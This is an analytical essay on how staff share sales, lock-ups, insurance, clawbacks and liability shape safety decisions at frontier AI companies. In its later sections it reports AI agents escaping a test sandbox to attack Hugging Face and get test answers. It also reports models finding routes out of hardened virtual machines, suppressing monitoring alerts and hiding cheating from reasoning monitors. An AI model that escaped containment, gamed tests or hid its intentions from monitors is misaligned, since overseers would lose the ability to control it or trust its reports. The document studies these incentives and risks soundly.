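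Trout reviewed two complications in the theory. T. Randolph Beard pointed out that the owners of a company that might go bankrupt don't bear the full cost of safety spending, because in bankruptcy that money would have gone to the victims anyway. With a 15% chance of bankruptcy, each dollar spent on safety costs the owners only about 85 cents. Shavell answered that this matters less when the disaster is unlikely. If the chance of bankruptcy is one in a thousand, each dollar costs them 99.9 cents.

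Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added that owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. A company that mainly fears bankruptcy from lawsuits may therefore take more care than it should, while one that mainly fears losing its customers takes less care than limited liability alone would predict. The second case describes a company in a race rather well. The $1 trillion in the example already covers the first effect, because the share price of a listed AI company includes the profits that investors expect.

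Most of the evidence that companies behave this way comes from pollution. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), a study of oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required a form of insurance that made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers drilled less and did considerably less environmental damage, while most large producers didn't change, presumably because they could already pay for their own spills. Frontier AI companies are much larger than any of these producers, but the disasters people fear from them are also much larger than these spills.

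### What compulsory insurance can repair

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself against claims it would never pay in full, so Trout argues that the law has to require the insurance.

Insurance could give shareholders more reason to reduce the risk of a disaster. Suppose a $10 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. An insurer covering all of it would have to charge at least $10 billion a year. If the company halved the risk and the insurer noticed, the premium would fall by $5 billion a year. Without insurance, halving the risk would save shareholders only a tenth as much, about $500 million a year on average, because they can't lose more than the company is worth.

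The company also has to pay the premium every year, whether or not a disaster happens. An employee who plans to sell next year can ignore a disaster that would probably come later, but a high premium cuts profits now and lowers the price of the shares. On a $10 million stake, the $5 billion saving is worth $50,000 a year. Insurance can thus give early sellers a reason to care about losses that would otherwise come after they sold.

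Whether insurance makes a company more careful depends on whether the premium responds to what the company does. If the insurer pays for the whole disaster, the company may survive and people who kept their shares may lose very little. They then have less reason to be careful than they had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's work, and refusing to cover anyone who ignores their safety rules. They also sometimes pay for research. For example, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, which no single car maker could do as credibly.

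Trout concluded that insurance is most useful against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. People who have never dealt with a company can't punish it by going elsewhere, as customers can when a product is faulty. Founders also tend to be optimistic about dangers that have never occurred, while an insurer has a financial reason to estimate them more soberly.

A race between companies is harder for insurance to fix. An accurate premium makes a company pay for the risk it creates, but the company will pay it and keep racing if being first is worth more. The insurer can still set a minimum standard by refusing to cover companies that fall short of it, since it has no stake in which customer wins. Trout expected this to prevent the worst carelessness without making companies as careful as they should be. The argument also applies only to accidents, because nobody can buy insurance for their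 own deliberate attack.

Insurers have limited liability as well. An insurer with $300 billion could not pay a $10 trillion claim in full, and competition may lead it to charge too little for a risk that would bankrupt it anyway. It would never have to pay for an extinction, a problem that Tan's advance deposit avoids.

A company could also keep a large reserve instead of buying insurance. According to Trout, reserves work better in economists' models when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance works better when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be. But no AI company could set aside $10 trillion, and a company that relied on a reserve would have no insurer to inspect it.

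### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power stations have operated under a scheme like this for decades. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed adapting it to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would owe compensation even if it had been careful, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it.

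The nuclear insurers share the risk through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. Since they aren't competing for customers, none can win business by being lenient with a dangerous plant, and they can share the cost of expertise. The pool's engineers inspect the plants regularly and send recommendations to the operators.

The operators also own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. To join it, a company must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. After managers at one company ignored warnings, the institute reported the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Losing a job is a stronger threat to a manager than a small fall in the value of their shares, and selling the shares doesn't remove that threat.

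Inspections, peer pressure and the fear of stricter regulation seem to have kept operators careful, and prices may have mattered less. In the 2025 paper, Trout noted that the government's part of the scheme charged roughly flat rates, so a safer plant did not pay less for it. The government eventually phased out its promise to cover losses and had the industry share more of the risk. An AI scheme that copied the insurance but not the inspections might achieve little.

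The maximum would also need rethinking, because Trout's two aims for it now conflict. Trout wanted it well above what a developer could pay, so that compulsory insurance would increase the amount at stake. In 2024 Trout also suggested that a maximum far above about $200 billion would mostly reduce how much AI companies did, without making them more careful. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before the listing, and with the money it raised there the company could pay more than $200 billion from cash alone.

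A $200 billion maximum would therefore protect shareholders. The employee with the $10 million stake in the $1 trillion company could lose at most $2 million from lawsuits, and less with insurance, whereas today that employee could lose the whole stake. The maximum would have to be several trillion dollars to have the effect Trout wanted, and insurers probably couldn't provide that much cover. Trout expected the government to deal with whatever nobody could insure.

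By 2025 Trout favoured an insurance requirement that covered only catastrophes, with one specialised insurer for the few leading developers. Ideally the developers would own this insurer together, as the nuclear operators own theirs. Trout would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers nobody else. A captive's money belongs to the developer's own shareholders, so it adds no outside party with a reason to say no.

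### Anthropic's account of its own risks

Before a listing, companies have to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's registration statement spends more than 90 pages and 69,800 words on this. Meta's equivalent had 15,600 words.

In these pages Anthropic repeatedly restates dangers to the public as dangers to the company. For example, it writes that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that the resulting safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational damage "could adversely affect our business". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a similar passage about AI progressing faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard its models.

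Anthropic's warning about existential risk also appears in a section about events that could harm the company's reputation, business, finances and results, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, called for a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Some of what they objected to is a result of the type of document. Investors use a prospectus to decide whether to buy shares, and they can avoid losses from a lawsuit against Anthropic by not buying any. That choice doesn't protect the public from a dangerous AI system, and a law written to protect investors doesn't require a company to tell the public how to avoid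 one.

The filing describes both sides of the employee's security review. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a safety failure could bring lawsuits, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust. It also said that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model that needed more testing, which could weaken its position against competitors. The harm from a delay is near and fairly certain, while the harm from a safety failure may never come, so an employee with a short financial horizon will tend to give the delay more weight.

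In another passage, Anthropic warned that even if its own models do no harm, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want OpenAI to be careful. Swapping half their stake for OpenAI shares wouldn't remove that reason, and it would give them little protection if both companies' shares fell together. To protect themselves against that, they would have to sell their shares and buy assets outside the industry.

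Anthropic said its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Nolan reported that Anthropic also wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes added that insurers might also lack the expertise.

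AI companies can buy insurance for only a tiny fraction of the harms in Trout's proposals. Semafor put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though accounts of the amount differed. That would pay for 0.003% of a $10 trillion disaster. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reported that insurance did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, that the company has promised to compensate some parties for certain losses without limit, and that insuring its directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

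Insurers have been trying to take on less of this risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cited a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from companies' policies. EconoFact explained that insurers have too little reliable data to predict large AI losses. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. This would help victims get paid sooner, but it wouldn't increase what shareholders could lose, because the money was already theirs.

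### What bankers took out before the collapse of 2008

The 2008 failures of two American investment banks are the usual test case for whether people who can sell early take more risks. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns for $10 a share in a rescue that the Federal Reserve supported. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six months later, and its shares became worthless.

Many people thought these collapses disproved the idea that pay had encouraged recklessness. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman, supposedly lost $1 billion by keeping his shares to the end. They argued that executives with so much to lose can't have been gambling for a quick profit.

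Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked this against the banks' official filings by adding up the cash bonuses and share-sale proceeds that the top five executives at each bank received between 2000 and 2008. The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009) summarised the totals as $491 million in bonuses and $1,966 million from shares, in January 2009 dollars. That is an average of $246 million per executive, about 80% of it from selling shares.

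The executives lost a great deal. The shares held by James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, fell in value by more than $900 million, according to the Huffington Post (2009). But as a group the executives had taken out much more cash than their shares were worth at the start of the period, so they finished well ahead, unlike ordinary shareholders who had held on since 2000.

This is good evidence that early sales can protect people from a firm-level disaster, but much weaker evidence that the sales made anyone reckless. Each executive who still owned shares in 2008 would have been richer if the bank had survived. Selling a little every year is also ordinary prudence and doesn't require foreseeing a collapse. Bebchuk and colleagues concluded only that the executives' losses don't rule out pay as a cause of excessive risk-taking. They studied ten executives at two banks, both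 of which failed, so they couldn't compare these executives with more cautious ones elsewhere.

Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz made that kind of comparison in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011). They took 95 American banks at the end of 2006, measured how closely each chief executive's wealth depended on the bank's share price, and compared this with the bank's performance from July 2007 to December 2008. If large shareholdings made executives careful, the banks whose chiefs had the most at stake should have done better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they did, and some evidence that they did worse.

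The chief executives also didn't sell their shares as the crisis approached. On average they lost at least $30 million each, and the median loss was more than $5 million. They probably didn't know what was coming. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggested that they had made choices they thought shareholders would welcome, but that turned out badly.

The two studies are compatible. Bebchuk and colleagues counted all the shares executives sold over nine years, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz asked whether chief executives had large holdings just before the crisis and whether they sold in time. An executive could have sold $200 million of shares by 2006 and still lost another $200 million in 2008. Together, the studies suggest that a locked-in executive will avoid a danger to the firm only if they can see it. They also suggest that acting in shareholders' interests is different from being careful, particularly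 when creditors or the government will bear part of the loss.

The bank failures also show how quickly a firm-level disaster can spread. American share prices fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009. A banker who had sold Lehman shares and bought a broad share index would have had less than half of the money left at the lowest point, while one who had bought government bonds would have kept all of it.

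### Stock options and product recalls

Bank losses mainly cost people money, so a contaminated food or a faulty medical device might be a closer comparison with an unsafe AI model. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied American companies that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. They compared the share of each chief executive's pay that came as stock options with the company's later product recalls.

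Companies that relied more on options were more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls overall. The link was weaker for chief executives who had founded the company or had been in the job for a long time. The researchers argued that options make executives less cautious, because options reward large gains and don't punish large losses.

For example, if a share trades at $80 and a rushed product would send it to $120 or $20 with equal probability, the average outcome is $70, so someone who owns the share loses $10 on average. Someone with an option to buy at $80 makes $40 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, for an average gain of $20.

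The study doesn't prove that options cause recalls. Boards may give more options to the heads of fast-growing companies, which launch more products and so have more that can go wrong. A recall can also be a sign of care, since a company that tests its products thoroughly will find more faults.

The finding applies better to some AI staff than to others. Early employees may have options to buy shares at a few dollars each. With a purchase price of $5, the option in the example is worth $75 before the gamble and $65 on average afterwards, so its owner loses an average of $10, as an ordinary shareholder would. Restricted stock units also behave like shares. The temptation is strongest for someone whose options have a purchase price close to the current share price, usually a recent recruit or an executive with a new grant.

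But ordinary shares resemble options when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Shareholders in a $1 trillion company keep the full gain if a dangerous model succeeds, but bear none of the loss beyond $1 trillion if it fails. Converting an employee's options into shares would somewhat reduce the temptation to risk the company's value, but would do much less to reduce the temptation to risk damage greater than that value.

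Anthropic's founders most resemble the bank chiefs who kept their shares. If a scandal destroyed 90% of the company's value, each would lose about $18 billion, far more than the $280 million protected by November's sale, so they have a strong financial reason to prevent a scandal they can foresee. An ordinary employee who sells at every opportunity over the next few years will end up more like the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman, with most of their money outside the company and less financial reason to spend time arguing for the security review.

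## Which safety decisions are left exposed to short-termism

An employee who sells shares at every opportunity has more reason to care about a safety decision if a failure would hurt the company before they can sell. The decisions most exposed to short-termism are those where a failure would seriously damage the company, but only after the people responsible have sold. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured this exposure.

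| Decision | Would failure hurt the company? | When would the damage arrive? | Exposure to early selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping products reliable and safe for customers | Yes | Days or weeks | Low |
| Containing models during internal tests | Yes, if they harm outsiders | Weeks for a scandal, years for a court judgment | Medium |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Yes, if the theft comes to light | Perhaps years | High |
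| Testing thoroughly before a release | Yes, if a flaw surfaces | Months or years | High near a listing or the end of a lock-up |
| Disclosing safety incidents | Yes | At once after disclosure, later after concealment | High |
| Avoiding conduct that leads to lawsuits | Yes | Years | High |
| Research that helps only against extinction | Yes, along with everyone else | The date makes no difference | None through share sales |

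### Failures that hurt the company quickly

A lock-up of a few months gives staff about as much reason as a lock-up of ten years to prevent failures that quickly lower the share price. Suppose an AI coding assistant starts deleting customers' files. Customers notice the same day, and the company's shares fall 20% within a week. An employee who had $10 million of shares and could sell only 10% of them before the fall loses $1.8 million on the rest. A colleague with the same holding who planned to sell everything next month loses $2 million. Only staff who have already sold all their shares avoid a loss.

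Anthropic has another reason to avoid visible failures. As Ortutay noted, it courts business customers by emphasising safety, so an embarrassing accident would damage one of its main selling points.

However, a product can harm users long before the company pays for it. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT was hurting children, giving adults dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into the product. If the states are right, some of the harm came well before the legal costs. Employees who sold shares in OpenAI's $6.6 billion tender offer of October 2025 will keep their money whatever the courts decide.

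### Failures that hurt the company later

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission or its safeguards. Suppose better protection would cost 1% of the company's value and prevent a theft that has a 3% chance each year of coming to light and would then cut the share price by 20%. An employee who will sell in a year would be paying 1% to avoid an average loss of 0.6%, and so has a financial reason to oppose the protection. Over five years, the chance of the theft coming to light rises to about 14% and the average loss avoided to about 2.8%. The protection pays for itself after about twenty months, so a lock-up would have to last longer than that, two years for example, to give the employee a financial reason to support it. A one-year lock-up would be too short.

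As with other hidden risks, this works only if buyers can't see the weakness. Security is hard to judge from outside, and a thief has good reason to keep quiet. The company's loss may also be much smaller than the public's. Newer models could make stolen weights commercially worthless within a year or two, while the thief could still use them for cyberattacks. Longer lock-ups don't help with this gap between the company's loss and the public's.

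Testing before a release is most exposed when staff are about to sell. The Anthropic employee with 100,000 shares can sell 35,000 after the annual results and must keep 55,000 for longer. Releasing a model before the results would raise the share price from $80 to $84 in time for the sale, earning the employee an extra $140,000. Testing for two more months would bring the same rise, but too late for the sale. However, the model may have a flaw that would eventually take $24 off the price, costing the employee $1.32 million on the locked shares. On average, the employee gains from rushing if the chance of a flaw is below about 10.6%. The employee would gain nothing by rushing if all 90,000 remaining shares were locked, but if all of them were for sale, would gain however likely the flaw was.

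American law forbids insiders to sell shares while they know something important that the public doesn't, so an employee who has found the flaw can't legally sell. The law does much less about flaws that nobody has looked for. It may even give a team with a sale coming up a reason to test less, because testing could reveal something that would block the sale. OpenAI's staff may soon face sale dates too, since the company plans to go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

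Disclosure has a similar problem. Suppose that reporting an incident lowers the share price by 3% today, while hiding it has no effect on the price unless someone exposes it later, when the price would fall by 15%. An employee who can't sell before the exposure should prefer disclosure if the chance of exposure is above 20%. Someone who will sell next month, before any exposure, is better off if the company keeps quiet, however likely exposure is.

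California alleged that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of autonomous agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The two counts may define an incident differently, and a company can have other reasons not to disclose one, such as an unfixed security hole. The allegation doesn't connect the gap to anyone's share sales.

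The cost of a lawsuit against a company usually falls on whoever owns the shares when the court rules, but an executive who is sued personally can't escape the claim by selling shares. Florida's June 2026 case over ChatGPT, for example, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside five OpenAI entities and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). However, insurance or a promise from the company to pay its executives' legal costs may remove much of the threat, and most staff will never face a suit like this.

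### Research that pays off only against extinction

Some research, such as work on controlling systems far more capable than any that exist, would matter only if it prevented extinction. Selling shares doesn't protect anyone from the consequences of neglecting this research. Its cost may lower the price an employee gets for shares sold next month, but an employee who keeps the shares minds the cost nearly as much.

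Planning to sell soon only slightly raises how much an employee must value survival to support the extra testing that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points. An employee who keeps their shares must value survival at more than $12.6 million. One who will sell next month, at a price 5% lower because of the delay, loses about $285,000 on average and must value it at more than about $14.3 million. Banning next month's sale would lower that threshold by only about an eighth.

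This research can still lose out when managers divide up the budget. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. At that rate, a company that spends $5 billion running models in training and tests would need another $1 billion to monitor them. A research team that wants computing power has to compete with monitoring and new products, even if the company pays everyone in cash.

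Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Marks added that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

A manager who thinks extinction is a fantasy will see drawbacks and no benefit in guarding against it. Marks reported, though, that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If so, disbelief is probably a bigger obstacle among investors and customers than among the people running these companies. Nolan noted that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use more powerful models to work out how to make later ones safe. That hope can justify building the powerful models first, whether or not anyone is about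 to sell shares.

### Do ordinary failures and extinction share causes?

The discussion so far has treated ordinary failures and extinction as separate problems, but the same weakness might cause a scandal this year and extinction later. An employee who neglects that weakness to protect a share sale would then also raise the risk of extinction, even though having sold the shares would not help them if extinction happened.

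How much skipping safety precautions raises the risk of extinction depends on how far the causes of extinction and ordinary failures overlap. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5%, and a fraction *f* of that risk comes from the same weaknesses as ordinary failures. If precautions would halve the risk from those weaknesses, skipping them leaves the chance of extinction *f* × 2.5 percentage points higher than it would be with them. The difference is zero if the causes don't overlap, one point if *f* is 40%, and 2.5 points if the causes are identical.

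A measure that reduces both dangers also changes who objects. Suppose it lowers the value of the shares by 5% when things go well, but makes the good outcome seven percentage points more likely, with six points coming from firm-level disaster and one from extinction. The table uses the earlier $10 million stake and leaves out the value of staying alive.

| Employee | Average change in money |
|---|---|
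| Must keep the shares | +$318,000 |
| Has already sold everything | +$100,000 |
| Will sell next month, to buyers who see only the delay | −$380,000 |

When causes overlap, the weeks before an employee's share sale seem more dangerous than the years after it, because only an employee with a sale coming up loses money. Critics often worry most about people who have already cashed out.

#### The case for shared causes

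Containment is the clearest example. Companies run untrusted models in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the models can access. If an agent can break out of a sandbox to cheat on a test, a more capable one with worse aims could probably break out too, and the same fix guards against both. Monitoring is similar. A company that can't spot its agents attacking a website will struggle to spot them preparing something worse.

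Tan, whose model of an AI race appeared earlier, argued that survivable catastrophes and extinction both stem from a powerful AI not doing what its makers intended. A developer deploying the system can't reliably estimate the odds of one kind of catastrophe versus the other. Tan therefore expected a penalty for deploying without a safety certificate to reduce both risks.

Tan assumes this rather than deriving it from the model. Two dangers can have different causes even if nobody can estimate the odds of either. The penalty would also work only if the certificate tested for whatever causes the worst outcomes. A certificate that tested whether a model leaks customers' records could prevent many lawsuits without reducing the risk of extinction.

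#### The case against

Some failures may appear only in stronger systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that could work on hard problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, it failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. Running those tests more carefully might not have helped, because they weren't designed to detect these failures.

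But OpenAI then used the failures to build new tests, so an ordinary problem did teach it something about more capable models. Learning this way works only if the first failure is survivable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an outside investigator of July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If that is right, companies can't count on learning about the worst failures from milder ones.

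A second objection is that fear of scandal can give a company a reason to hide symptoms. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. Suppose a model tries to cheat 100 times and the monitor catches 90 attempts. One company fixes the cause, so the model tries only 20 times and the monitor catches 18. Another punishes the model whenever it writes about cheating, so the model still tries 100 times but the monitor catches only 18 attempts. Both companies can report that incidents fell from 90 to 18.

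This danger isn't purely hypothetical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research finding that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew about the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

Lawsuits can also discourage openness. When California sued OpenAI, the attorney general cited the company's own reports that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another company might decide to publish less. Longer lock-ups could make this worse, since staff who must keep their shares for years have more to lose from a scandal and may try to avoid one by hiding problems as well as by being careful.

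The overlap is probably large for containment, monitoring and computer security, and much smaller for giving the right goals to a system more capable than its overseers. Nobody has a good estimate of *f*, and it may shrink over time if companies fix the shared weaknesses first and leave the problems that only stronger systems have.

### What the 2026 incidents cost

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test because the failure quickly became public. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out, and according to California's complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. They reached five customer datasets, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers'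 data or services.

| Event in 2026 | Time since OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July | Known cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to riskier research computing | Started immediately after the incident | Expensive engineering work and research delays |
| Announcement of a two-week training pause, 18 August | Four weeks | Two weeks of one kind of training on models meant for release; its largest planned run still on hold |
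| Second pause, 20 September to 1 October | Two months | About eleven days of training and testing its most capable models |
| Federal Trade Commission's confirmation of its inquiry, mid-October | Nearly three months | Not public |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | Nearly four months | Undecided |

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Its valuation rose by about $400 billion between March and early November, or roughly $12 billion to $13 billion a week. As a crude estimate, if the two-week pause had delayed all of that growth by two weeks, it would have cost shareholders about $25 billion, or 2% of the company's value. The true figure is probably lower because much of the company kept working.

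The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The work done after the July break-in clearly hadn't closed every route out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* then described how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new paths to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep software contained. This supports the case for shared causes for containment, because a company would have to close the same routes to hold a much more dangerous system.

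#### Lawsuits and inquiries

By August, a coalition of state attorneys general was demanding answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

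California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, or about $3 for someone with a $10 million stake. If it counted one violation for each of ten million misled Californians, the penalties would total $50 billion, and the same person would lose $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost more than the penalties. Some staff will probably sell more shares before any of this is settled.

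The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A month after the FTC confirmed the inquiry, Anthropic still priced its listing above the range it had first proposed.

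#### Whether valuations moved

OpenAI's valuation didn't visibly fall after the break-in. Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March, and its staff sold about $7 billion of shares at the same valuation in a tender offer that became public on 11 August. That price is weak evidence of the break-in's effect, because OpenAI had planned the sale in March, according to 李 in *IPO前再套现*. By September, OpenAI was in early talks with investors about a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reported. In November, it raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

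OpenAI's valuation may still have suffered. Press reports put its original target at $1.4 trillion, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, denied that the figure came from the company. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) linked the smaller round to a sell-off in AI stocks. Some investors had also cut their expectations for Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which suggests the whole industry had become less popular with investors. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions in tests. OpenAI's reported growth of 70% in a single quarter could also have hidden a substantial loss in value, and the funding round came ten days before California sued.

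Still, a serious containment failure did little visible harm to the valuation of locked-in shareholders' stock. This makes longer lock-ups less likely to make staff careful, because they work only if carelessness eventually hurts the shares.

The August sale also doesn't look like insiders unloading hidden risks on outsiders. OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors as before, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Any hidden risk therefore stayed with the remaining shareholders, including staff who hadn't sold. The break-in had been public for three weeks when news of the sale came out. Staff who sold also missed a rise of about 47% in the company's valuation by November.

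OpenAI slowed down even though no fall in its valuation forced it to. It may have feared regulators, its own staff's reaction or what its models might do. But on 28 August, only ten days after announcing that its largest planned run was on hold, it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best released one, Nolan reported. Anthropic also kept developing AI. It argued in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

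Tan predicted that disasters short of extinction would not stop the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything. The companies' behaviour mostly fits this prediction, although OpenAI's pauses show that such incidents can slow one company for a few weeks.

### What longer lock-ups, deferral and clawbacks could reach

A longer lock-up on staff shares would help most with weight security, disclosure, and testing near a sale date. Anthropic already gets some of this benefit by releasing shares in steps. But a lock-up does nothing about damage beyond the company's total value, and staff who still hold shares would continue to bear part of the cost of measures against extinction.

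Equity might also affect who can afford to leave. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked whether newly rich staff would quit. But someone with little cash may find it harder to resign over safety while most of their vested shares are still locked.

Deferred pay is money the company promises now and pays years later. If the sum is fixed, deferred pay can work quite differently from locked shares. Suppose an employee will receive $10 million in five years if the company can still pay, and nothing after a firm-level disaster or extinction. The table compares this employee with the earlier ones, again leaving out the value of staying alive.

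| Employee | Security review that protects the company | Extra testing against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all the shares | +$204,000 | −$252,000 |
| Will receive $10m in deferred cash | +$600,000 | +$200,000 |
| Sold everything | $0 | +$200,000 |

Deferred cash seems better than a long lock-up on shares for people who make safety decisions. A precaution that lowers the share price doesn't reduce a fixed cash payment, and anything that helps the company survive makes the payment more likely. But staff may not seriously worry that a trillion-dollar company will fail to pay them, and they could protect the payment by hiding a scandal. The company would also have to find the cash, and people who expect the shares to soar might refuse the offer.

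A clawback lets a company take back money it has already paid, even from people who have since sold their shares. American listing rules require companies to recover some executive bonuses after certain accounting errors. These rules don't cover safety failures, or ordinary shares that vest with time.

To deter a rushed release, a clawback has to take more than the seller gained. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw with an even chance of coming to light, releasing the product at once earns the seller an extra $20 a share. If the company takes back that $20 whenever the flaw comes to light, the seller still gains $10 a share on average. The company has to take more than $40 to make the gamble unattractive, or more than $80 if it recovers the money only half the time. Recovering that much would be difficult if the seller had spent the money or given it to charity.

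If a company claws back past earnings after any serious incident, staff have a strong reason not to report one. It could instead reserve clawbacks for people who concealed an incident or knowingly skipped a required test, and let those who reported a problem early keep their money. This would require good records of who knew what. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. That documentation could provide some of these records.

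Lock-ups, deferral and clawbacks give staff a reason to fear for the company, but that fear can reduce the risk of extinction only to the extent that *f* is above zero. Deferred cash also removes some of the shareholder's reason to oppose precautions.

### Findings that would settle the dispute

Anthropic's lock-up ends in steps, which could help show whether sale dates affect safety decisions. If they do, we would expect the company to test less in the weeks before each date and disclose more incidents in the weeks after. OpenAI would be a useful comparison because it faces similar competition but its shares won't trade publicly until at least 2027.

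Anthropic may also time releases around its financial results for ordinary business reasons, so release dates alone wouldn't show that share sales influenced decisions. An outside evaluator would need confidential records of who made each decision, what they recommended, how many shares they held and when they could sell. The evaluator could then isolate the effect of timing by comparing people with equal stakes but different sale dates, and the effect of size by comparing people with the same sale dates but different stakes. If staff locked in for years resist expensive testing as much as colleagues about to sell, the size of the stake is probably the bigger problem. There may be too few major releases to detect small effects, but a tendency to halve testing time before a sale should be visible.

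The argument over shared causes needs different evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems and helped investigate the July break-in, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would check whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fix dealt with the cause.

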